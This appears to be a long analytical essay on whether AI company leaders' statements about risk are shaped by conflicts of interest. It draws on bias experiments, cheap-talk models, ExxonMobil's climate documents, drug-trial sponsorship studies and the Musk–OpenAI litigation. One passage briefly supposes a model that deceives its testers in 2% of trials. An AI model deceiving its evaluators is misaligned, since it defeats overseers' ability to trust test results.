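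A leader's statements can therefore be sincere and still serve the company's interests. Altman could say exactly what he believes and still be wrong in a direction that suits OpenAI, and Huang's reassurances could be just as honest and err in Nvidia's favour.

The best evidence for this kind of bias comes from experiments on students, volunteers and auditors, who had far less at stake than an AI executive. But the researchers could compare people who had seen the same evidence, which interviews with executives don't allow.

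### Two sides of a mock lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a motorcycle accident. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages of case materials. A judge had read them too and awarded $30,560, but the students did not know the figure. Each student guessed the award before negotiating, and a close guess earned money or marks towards a grade. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they did not settle, the judge's award applied.

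In the 26 pairs that received no other instructions, the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by $21,783 on average, or about 70% of the actual award. Nobody gained from a wrong guess, so the students apparently believed their own side's case. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle.

The researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier experiments, simply warning students about the bias had not worked. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. An executive who admits a conflict of interest may therefore be no less biased than one who doesn't.

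Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment that tested when the bias arises. Some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. The researchers expected more bias in the first group, because it is easier to read evidence selectively than to revise a fair estimate already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed their experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that selective evaluation of information causes the bias.

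The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Students who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner's analysis, which combined the old expectations with the new data, favoured the conclusion that there was no effect. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous.

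If the order of events does matter, it matters for AI founders too. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity ten months before OpenAI's launch, so OpenAI's interests are unlikely to have shaped that judgement much. They could have shaped his later judgements more, because he has read the evidence published since then as the head of an AI company.

### Paying people to be accurate

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested whether people would correct the bias if they had a good enough reason to.

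The first involved 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an investor. The difference is modest, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

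For the second experiment, the researchers put 112 volunteers in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients and then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, which the clients never saw. The researchers told the agents to be impartial and paid them an extra $3 if their estimate fell within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

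The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had affected their estimates, the sellers' agents said it had raised them by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents said it had lowered them by $0.13 million. But the sellers' agents were $3.6 million above the experts, and the buyers' agents were $4.2 million below. Other reasons amateurs might disagree with experts would not explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions.

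The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win future business from the client. The pay scheme affected the advice agents gave openly but had no significant effect on their private estimates. Agents who could win future business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others, and most of the changes they suggested made the valuation more extreme.

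In the third experiment every agent received a fixed fee, but the private estimates still differed: $16.5 million for the sellers' agents and $11.3 million for the buyers'. The agents were also overconfident. 57% accepted a bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

These results suggest that the size of a leader's shareholding is a poor measure of bias. Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give most of theirs away, but speaking for a company every day may be enough to make its case seem stronger to the speaker. But the experiments can't show that money makes no difference. They involved a few dollars, whereas Amodei's stake is worth billions, and 56 agents split among three pay schemes are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

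The cause is also disputed. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people give up the role, when they no longer have a motive to distort anything. On this reading, people who argue for one side build a coherent story around it that they cannot easily undo. An executive who sold every share, or even resigned, might therefore keep believing much the same things.

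Evidence from real negotiations is harder to interpret. Autor describes a survey that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were fair comparisons for pay. Their choices appeared self-serving, but he notes that they may have been answering strategically. Anyone studying AI executives has the same problem. That is why the private estimates in the company-valuation experiments are so useful. The agents had nobody to impress when they made those estimates, and they still favoured their clients.

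### Moral seduction

The experiments lasted a few hours at most, while an executive may spend a decade in the job. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose that bias can grow over such a period through "moral seduction", in which professionals gradually slant their conclusions without noticing how far they have moved.

Their example is an auditor whose client uses an accounting method at the edge of what the rules allow. In the first year, the auditor lets it pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it, partly because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the two are covering up the violations together. The auditor would probably have refused if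 the client had asked for this at the start.

An AI company could follow a similar path. Suppose a founder who fears catastrophe decides to build only models weaker than the best available, in order to study them safely. A year later the founder decides that research on weak models is out of date and matches the competition. The year after that, customers are waiting, so the company shortens its testing by a few weeks. Each decision is small, and reversing one would mean admitting that the decisions before it were mistakes. (This is an invented case, not the history of any company.)

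Moore and colleagues also explain why the threat of punishment may not stop the process. An auditor who objects loses the client now, while a scandal is uncertain and years away. An AI executive who delays a model likewise loses revenue immediately to reduce a danger that may never materialise. Having to justify decisions doesn't necessarily help either. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to look for reasons to agree with it. They think more self-critically when they respect the audience but can't guess its opinion.

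At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo that would prove an auditor had been knowingly corrupt. Moore and colleagues argue that if the real threat is unconscious bias, there may be no such document, because there was no corrupt intent to record. Likewise, if incentives bias AI executives unconsciously, a search through their emails may find no evidence that they knowingly misrepresented when AI risks will arise.

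Auditors have written rules, so an outsider can tell roughly when an auditor has broken them. AI companies have no agreed standard for how fast they may build a dangerous technology, which makes gradual drift easier to fall into and harder to prove.

### Self-deception as a way of deceiving others

Moral seduction treats bias as something that happens to people under pressure. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers suggest that bias is also useful, arguing that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. People who believe their own false claims are less likely to give themselves away than conscious liars, and they avoid the mental effort of keeping a lie consistent.

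A founder who truly believes that their company will protect humanity should be better at recruiting researchers and raising money than one who is pretending. Investors and employees may then reward the belief whether or not it is correct.

McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that the proposal ignores the moral cost people feel when they deceive, and does not explain why listeners would find self-deceptive speech credible. They think some of these statements are signals that people send to themselves about what kind of person they are, which would explain why the statements can sound like rituals and why self-deceivers do not always seem to believe what they say. Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, objects that if humans were merely machines for surviving and reproducing, they would have no reason to misinform themselves, since a machine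 can send a false signal without believing anything.

Von Hippel and Trivers replied to their critics in *Reflections on self-deception*. They counted ten major questions from them, including whether a self-deceiver must hold the true and false beliefs at the same time. The argument that executives are biased does not depend on the answers. Whether or not self-deception evolved to fool other people, the agents in the valuation experiments misjudged the company's value even when an accurate answer would have paid them more.

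### How selection can produce the same pattern

Leaders' beliefs could also line up with their companies' interests without anyone reasoning badly. People who think AI is harmless have little reason to found a company devoted to making it safe, and people who think it is too dangerous to build won't found an AI company. Founders who say that AI is dangerous but safest in their hands therefore come mostly from the people in between.

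Investors and departures narrow the group further. Investors usually prefer founders who are confident they can bring a product to market. Employees who think the company has become reckless may leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and those who remain are on average more comfortable with its direction.

Suppose a field contains 1,000 people who each hold one of three views about the chance of catastrophe. The figures in the table are invented.

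| Stage | People who say 2% | People who say 20% | People who say 70% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 250 | 500 | 250 | 28% |
| Try to found an AI company | 5 | 50 | 5 | 22.7% |
| Find investors | 2 | 20 | 1 | 20.6% |
| Still in charge five years later | 2 | 20 | 0 | 18.4% |

The leaders' average is almost ten percentage points below the field's, though nobody changed their mind. Twenty of the 22 leaders say 20%, compared with only half the field. This agreement mostly reflects who became a leader, though a reporter who interviewed all 22 might take it for a consensus.

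Selection can also make leaders more worried than the field. If 750 of the 1,000 said 2%, 200 said 20% and 50 said 70%, the field's average would be 9%. If the share of each group trying to found companies were the same as before, the founders' average would be about 14%. Investors' preferences also matter. Early backers such as Tallinn, who worried about AI themselves, may have favoured worried founders, whereas a fund buying Anthropic's shares in 2026 had little reason to favour them.

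### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The argument that best suits a founder from the middle group is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among those who build it. Anthropic has long explained its existence this way. The argument has at least five premises, all convenient for the person making it.

| Premise | Why it is convenient | Whether outsiders can check it |
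|---|---|---|
| Others will build powerful AI whether or not we do. | It removes most of the blame for building it. | **Partly:** they can measure how far behind competitors are. |
| Those others would be less careful than we are. | It flatters the speaker. | **Largely:** they can compare safety tests, accidents and broken promises. |
| Our joining will not make the race much faster or more reckless. | It lets the company ignore its own effect on competitors. | **Hardly:** they would need to know what would have happened without the company. |
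| Being among the leaders lets us make AI safer. | It turns growth and fundraising into safety work. | **Partly:** they can see whether competitors adopt the company's methods. |
| We will stop if it becomes too dangerous. | It makes every earlier step seem reversible. | **Only if** the company says in advance what would make it stop. |

A convenient premise can still be true. The first premise has decent support from Mozilla's estimate that the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the leaders. But that estimate also weakens the fourth premise, because a careful company with a four-month lead has only four months in which its caution makes much difference.

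The third premise is the hardest to check, and it may decide the whole argument. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careless company would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one a 10% chance. If the careful company stays out, the careless one is certain to win the race, and the risk is 30%. If the careful company joins and wins half the time, the risk falls to 20%. But suppose the extra competition makes both companies cut corners and raises each one's risk by half, to 45% and 15%. The average is then 30% again, and joining has not reduced the risk. So the argument can fail even if competitors are worse.

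Several founders have also used versions of the argument against each other. Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and later started xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also had doubts about OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about, and at most one of four leaders can be right if each believes their own company is the most careful.

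Motivated reasoning and selection would both make founders accept the argument too readily. Someone who rejects it will probably not start such a company, so the founders' agreement is weak evidence that it is sound. Founders can later reuse it to justify a larger model or an earlier release, because some competitor nearly always seems worse. The attack on Hugging Face should at least have made OpenAI's leaders less sure of the second premise.

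### An explanation that fits everything

The main objection to this view is that it can explain any statement a leader makes, so the statement itself is not evidence for it. If Amodei warns of catastrophe, proponents could say he has persuaded himself of it because it makes Claude sound powerful, and if he reassures people, they could say he has persuaded himself because it keeps regulators away. The same reasoning can be used against his critics, who also have careers and funding at stake.

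Testing the view requires deciding in advance which conclusion suits the speaker, then comparing the speaker's beliefs with something the speaker doesn't control. The three explanations predict different results.

| What to look at | Strategy | Sincere belief | Sincere belief shaped by interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public forecasts | They differ. | They agree. | They agree. |
| Mistakes in private forecasts, once the outcome is known | They do not consistently favour the company. | They do not consistently favour the company. | They usually favour the company. |
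| Private views of people at different companies who have the same evidence | They do not divide by employer. | They do not divide by employer. | They divide by employer. |
| Effect of listing the best arguments against one's own position | Private views stay about the same. | Private views stay about the same. | Private views become less favourable to the company. |

The second row is the most useful because it resembles the valuation experiments, in which the experts' figure revealed mistakes that the agents could not see. But it needs many forecasts with clear outcomes, so the occurrence or absence of a single catastrophe would not be enough. The third row is harder to interpret because selection could also divide people by employer. Knowing when people formed their views would help to separate the two causes, since selection implies that they held those views before they joined, while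 motivated reasoning implies that their views moved afterward.

The view also predicts more about how leaders judge their own companies than about when they expect catastrophe. Warnings and reassurance can both benefit Anthropic, so Amodei's interest does not clearly favour an early or a late date. It clearly favours the belief that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. If interest shapes his beliefs, he should rate Anthropic's caution more highly than a neutral expert with the same information would, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind should each overrate their own company's caution too.

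## How to assess a conflict of interest

Almost anything an AI executive says about risk fits at least two of the three explanations, so collecting more quotations will rarely show which one is right. It is more useful to work out what each explanation rules out and then look for that. Researchers who study oil companies and drug trials have tested interested parties in this way, and an outsider could do the same with AI leaders in five steps:

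1. List what the speaker could gain or lose, including control, legal exposure and reputation as well as money, and note the date, because interests change.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts before reading the statements, including a result that would count against it.
3. Collect every public statement from a fixed period and sort them all by the same rules, whoever made them.
4. Compare people who had similar evidence but different interests.
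5. Look for private records and costly acts, where a believer and a pretender are most likely to differ.

Writing down predictions before reading executives' statements matters most for a company like Anthropic, which can gain from both warnings and reassurance. An analyst who starts with the statements can always find an interest to fit them. Beforehand, the analyst might predict that a strategic leader would stress AI's power while raising money, then stress how well the company controls it while lawmakers debate a binding rule. The opposite pattern would count against that prediction.

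For each statement, the analyst could record the date, the audience, which of the four framings it uses, and whether the speaker raised the subject or was answering a question. Altman's emphasis on election manipulation when he testified to Congress, for example, looks more calculated if the analyst doesn't check what the members asked him. Famous quotations are a poor sample because people tend to repeat the most extreme statements.

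Good comparisons are hard to find. The ideal comparison for Amodei would be someone who had seen the same unreleased models and had no stake in Anthropic. Former employees come closest, but some still own shares, and those who resigned in protest are not typical of the staff.

### How much a warning or a sacrifice should count

Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Its probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

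Suppose a leader is either sincere (privately fears catastrophe) or strategic (doesn't fear it and warns only when that helps the company), and a listener starts by thinking the two equally likely. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the leader does | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Odds of sincerity multiplied by | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% |
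|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Makes a large sacrifice to reduce the danger | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| Has the chance to make the sacrifice and doesn't | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |

The warning is very weak evidence of sincerity, because a strategic leader would probably have given it too. The sacrifice is much stronger evidence, even though most sincere leaders in this example would not make it. Because most would not, a leader's failure to make it is only weak evidence of pretence.

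Repeating a warning adds very little evidence, because a leader who has decided to warn for strategic reasons will keep doing so. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would multiply the odds by about 14, but ten speeches by one person are not independent.

The result also depends heavily on numbers nobody knows. If a strategic leader would make the sacrifice with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, the ratio falls from 8 to 2. An analyst should try a range of values and distrust any conclusion that holds only for one exact value.

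Even strong evidence that an executive is sincere does not settle whether their interests shaped the belief. An executive who came to fear a risk because the fear was convenient may warn about it, and make sacrifices, as readily as one who weighed the evidence fairly.

### Why talk alone carries so little information

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when only the speaker knows the truth and the listener's action affects them both. It shows that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

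Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. An executive knows the danger and wants the rules to be 0.1 stricter, perhaps because strict rules burden competitors. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules they want, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

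If the legislator believed exact figures, the executive would add 0.1 to the truth. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.1, the executive would add more, and the figures would soon be meaningless. But the executive can still credibly say "low" when the danger is below some cut-off, *a*, and "high" when it is above. The legislator then does best to choose the middle of the reported range, which is *a*/2 for "low" and (*a* + 1)/2 for "high".

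These messages stay honest only if an executive exactly at the cut-off doesn't care which one to send. With a bias of *b*, that executive wants rules at *a* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the legislator's two choices:

*a* + *b* = *a*/2 + 1/4, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The legislator chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and an executive at the cut-off wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. A third credible message would require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off reaches zero, so the executive would say "high" whatever the truth was, and the legislator would learn nothing.

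The same calculation in reverse gives a cut-off of 0.7 for an executive who wants rules 0.1 weaker than the danger warrants.

| Executive's bias | Message | Danger it covers | Legislator's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants stricter rules | "Low" | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Wants stricter rules | "High" | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| Wants weaker rules | "Low" | 0 to 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Wants weaker rules | "High" | 0.7 to 1 | 0.85 |

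When the executive who benefits from strict rules gives a warning, the risk could fall anywhere in 70% of the scale, so the warning is vague. The same warning from the executive who wants weak rules limits the risk to the top 30%, so a statement against interest deserves extra weight. If Huang, who sells chips, said that AI was about to become catastrophically dangerous, a legislator should react more strongly than if someone who gains from alarm said the same thing.

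The model fits AI poorly in two ways. In the model, the speaker knows how dangerous the technology is, but no AI executive does. The listener also knows the direction and size of the speaker's bias, but outsiders often can't tell whether Amodei's or Altman's interests favor overstating or understating the risk. A legislator who doesn't know whether to adjust a warning up or down can learn less from it than the table suggests.

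*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which listeners can verify what a speaker discloses, so the speaker can withhold information but not lie. Sworn testimony and securities filings fall between the two, because a false statement there can lead to punishment. A company's omissions from these documents can be as revealing as their contents.

### What makes a sacrifice informative

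A costly signal is an act that someone would lose too much by doing unless they held the belief they profess. A large loss is not enough to make an act a costly signal, because the act may also benefit the person.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that delaying a new model costs a company $1 billion in sales but earns it $600 million in extra business from customers who trust it more. A leader who cares only about profit would not delay, because the company would lose $400 million overall. A leader who fears catastrophe might delay, if they thought the reduced danger was worth more than $400 million, so the delay would be good evidence of that fear. If the delay earned $1.2 billion instead, both leaders would delay, and nobody could learn anything about their beliefs from it.

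An analyst also has to ask how much of a loss would fall on the leader personally. With a 1.3% stake, Amodei would bear only about $13 million of a $1 billion fall in Anthropic's value, and other shareholders would bear the rest. A leader would bear more of the loss personally by resigning or by making a binding promise that limits his or her control of the company. If regulators or a serious accident forced the company to pause, the pause would be weak evidence of the leader's sincerity however much it cost, because a strategic leader would have paused too.

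### ExxonMobil's private and public documents

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) is the best-known comparison of a company's private and public statements about a danger. Journalists had accused the oil company of knowing about global warming while casting doubt on it in public. ExxonMobil published some of the internal documents and challenged people to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Supran and Oreskes read them and compared them with the company's scientific papers and with its "advertorials" in The New York Times, which were paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles.

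Two researchers sorted 187 documents by whether each one acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, doubted it, did both, or took no position. One researcher coded every document. To check the coding, both independently coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

They also had to decide when doubt was reasonable, since a sceptic in 1980 had a better case than one in 2000. They treated doubt about whether the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt about whether people were responsible as reasonable until 1995. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, first reached each conclusion.

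| Kind of document | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those that acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

The figure for internal documents is less reliable than it looks. All but two of the documents date from before the 1990 cut-off, and without the allowance for reasonable doubt, 61% of the internal documents both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, while 17% simply acknowledged it. Most of the advertorials that expressed doubt came later, so the table partly compares what the company thought in the early 1980s with what it told the public in the late 1990s. The scientific papers are a better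 comparison because ExxonMobil's researchers were still publishing them when the advertorials appeared, and papers and advertorials from the same years contradicted each other.

The mixed internal documents also suggest how the company misled people without having to invent doubts. Its scientists had recorded both the likely warming and the uncertainties, but the advertorials mostly repeated the uncertainties. An analyst who searched only for outright lies could have missed this strategic framing.

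Parts of this method would work well on AI companies. Analysts could set the categories in advance, have a second person check the coding, and sort documents by audience. Dating the evidence matters even more in AI, where a forecast can become outdated within months. But AI has no equivalent of the 1990 and 1995 conclusions, because experts have not agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe is or when it might come. A coder would therefore struggle to judge which doubts or fears were unreasonable in a given year. ExxonMobil also had an obvious interest in promoting doubt, whereas an AI leader might express either more or less concern in public than in private.

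### Studies that drug companies pay for

Comparing a speaker's private and public documents cannot detect a bias that the speaker sincerely holds. Medical researchers can detect such bias by comparing studies, because many people with different interests study the same kinds of treatment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

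Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to conclude much.

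The industry-funded studies did not look worse by the usual standards. They were actually better at blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the bias came from something the standard checks do not measure. A company could, for example, test its drug against a weak alternative and run the test itself impeccably. (Some of the gap may also arise because companies pay for trials of the drugs they expect to work.)

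Based on six papers, the reviewers also found that the conclusions of industry-funded studies were 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results. A reader could check an AI company the same way, by reading its test results before its executive's account of them. If a model deceived its testers in 2% of trials, one executive could call that reassuring and another alarming, so it would be worth comparing how closely executives' descriptions match the results at different companies.

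The statistics will not transfer to AI soon, because Cochrane could draw on many studies with clear outcomes, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. The more useful lesson is that careful testing doesn't rule out bias, since a company still chooses which risks to test for.

### Why disclosing an interest is not enough

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. This seems sensible, since a listener who knows about the interest can allow for it.

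*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. In the experiment, advisers helped guessers estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Guessers earned money for accuracy, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose the conflict gave more biased advice than those who kept it secret, and guessers did not discount the advice enough.

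Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra bias. Some advisers felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, since they had been honest about their motive. Others exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount what they said. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies that tested both explanations.

The effect on advisers seems better supported than the effect on listeners. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a replication database entry on the 2011 work, lists one replication, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and records it as successful. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners less accurate or led them to discount the advice more.

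Researchers disagree about how far laboratory findings on disclosure apply elsewhere. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, since an adviser who exaggerates may lose them. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are often biased without intending to be, and their listeners can't spot the bias as easily.

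AI leaders are closer to the second case. A bad guess about a jar of coins can damage someone's reputation within minutes, because the coins can be counted, but a forecast of catastrophe with no date may never be proved wrong. An executive who begins a speech by admitting a financial interest may therefore come across as more honest, feel freer to exaggerate and face no correction. The main shareholdings are already public, but outsiders have no way to tell how much, or in which direction, to adjust an executive's claims to account for them.

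### An existing scorecard for leaders' warnings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) assessed seven companies on 33 indicators, including "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", which covers what AI leaders say about extreme risks. Anthropic came first with a C+, partly for its "proactive risk communication".

The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) defines the indicator as whether leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause catastrophe and communicate about it in an evidence-based way. It judges them on how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. It counts speeches, testimony and signed statements, but not technical papers or formal safety frameworks.

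The institute's measure captures openness about catastrophic risk reasonably well, but not sincerity. A leader who warned of extinction to impress investors could score as well as one who was frightened, while a leader who sincerely thought the risk was tiny would score badly. The institute reasons that willingness to discuss extreme risks indicates a precautionary approach, which the critics dispute. The same 2026 edition also finds that several companies' public messaging doesn't match their conduct, which is a good reason not to give much credit for public statements.

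The published grades are too broad to show the effect of executives' statements. Reviewers give one grade for a group of indicators, choose their own weights and keep their individual grades confidential. Anthropic's grade for information sharing fell from A- in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B+ in the summer of 2026. That grade covers ten indicators, from published system instructions to lobbying, so nobody outside the panel can tell whether Amodei's speeches contributed to the drop.

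The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades support that campaign. It exists to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. When it published the Summer 2025 grades, its president, Max Tegmark, said they showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for legally binding standards. The 2026 index also tracks whether companies have endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so the index partly measures agreement with a policy.

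Future of Life Institute staff chose outside reviewers with no conflicts of interest, but a reviewer with no stake in a company can still have a stake in an idea. David Krueger, a member of the panel, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and the evidence on Anthropic includes a list of the company's leaders who signed it. He may not have graded that group of indicators, since not every reviewer grades every group. However, the institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, with links, so someone who distrusts the index's grades can still use the collected statements.

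### The critics' own interests

Anyone who applies the procedure to Amodei or Altman should also apply it to their accusers. The table lists some interests the accusers are likely to have. These are inferences, like the ones about companies, and any particular accuser may not have acted on them.

| Critic | Possible gain | What the interest predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
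| Investor in AI startups | Startups worth more under light regulation | Calls warnings a plot to get regulation | Supports a rule that would cost those startups money |
| Head of a rival company | Customers, or freedom to sell or publish models | Calls a competitor's warning a sales tactic | Admits that the rival's own models carry the same danger |
| Government official | A larger role for the agency, or credit for economic growth | Depends on the post | Takes a position that costs the official power or allies |
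| Campaigner or academic | Donations, grants, readers | Says the danger he or she works on is the urgent one | Publishes evidence that weakens the case |

Sacks belongs in two rows, as an investor and a presidential adviser. His accusation that Anthropic was manipulating regulators was what economists call cheap talk. He would have made it whether he sincerely believed it or was protecting his investments, so it reveals little about his motive. Anyone can assess the accusation without knowing his motive, by checking it against the California law itself.

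Max von Thun's comments are somewhat more informative because he accepted a point that made his own case less dramatic. As a campaigner against monopolies, he had a reason to call the companies' safety talk a pretext for a cartel, but he accepted that their concerns were genuine.

People who dismiss AI risk can have less visible interests. Yampolskiy recounts that after one paper described how someone might deliberately build a malicious AI, senior researchers contacted its writers, worried about the effect on AI development and funding. He also thinks governments and activists may spread misinformation to steer the debate. He lists conflict of interest as only one source of scepticism about AI risk. Others include not having read the research and having answered only its weakest arguments, and neither requires a financial motive.

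In the dispute over ExxonMobil's climate communications, both sides investigated motives. The company's vice president, Vijay Swarup, objected that Supran and Oreskes's 2017 study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were once separate companies. He cited a negative review by an outside expert. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for that review and that Swarup had not disclosed the payment. They disclosed that the Rockefeller Family Fund had helped pay for their own study and that they had received fees for speaking and writing about it.

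None of those payments shows who was right. The more useful part of the reply is Supran and Oreskes's new analysis of 1,448 advertisements. They found that at most 4% of the advertorials Mobil and ExxonMobil had placed in The New York Times took a position on human-caused warming. The original sample was small mainly because most of the advertorials were about something else. They also coded Exxon and Mobil separately and concluded that each had misled the public. Readers who trust neither the company nor its critics can check both answers against the advertisements.

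## Whether private and legally binding statements match public ones

In 2024, Musk sued his fellow OpenAI founders Altman and Brockman, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit laboratory into a business (Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). The case made public emails, text messages and a private journal from the years when the founders were deciding what to tell the world about AI. These records are the AI industry's closest equivalent to ExxonMobil's internal documents. The founders' private messages largely agree with their public statements about how dangerous AI is, but much less with their public statements about openness and who should control the technology.

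The verdict does not help judge anyone's sincerity, because it addressed only whether Musk had sued in time. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had not. The time limits were three years for one claim and two for the other, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed those claims, and Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) notes that an antitrust question remained open.

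### Who chose the documents

| Material | How it became public | Who chose the extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's email to Musk of 25 May 2015 | Musk's lawsuit | Lawyers in the case |
| Emails in OpenAI's blog posts of March and December 2024 | OpenAI's website | OpenAI |
| Brockman's journal | Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence | Musk's lawyers, then OpenAI in reply |
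| Trial exhibits | The court, from 29 April 2026 | Lawyers for both sides |

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* traces the first email to the lawsuit, and The Verge (2026) catalogued the trial exhibits. Most of the other emails appear in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation whose editor checked each one against the originals. But a reader noticed that the court's copy of one 2017 email differs by a few words from the copy on OpenAI's website. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to prefer the court's copies.

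Each side accuses the other of quoting selectively. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI complained that Musk had cherry-picked Brockman's journal. It also compared a summary in Musk's court filing, in which he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", with a longer excerpt in which he discussed turning it into a "B-corp" or "C-corp", both for-profit companies. OpenAI had been selective too. It answered the lawsuit by publishing emails in which Musk supported its fundraising, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

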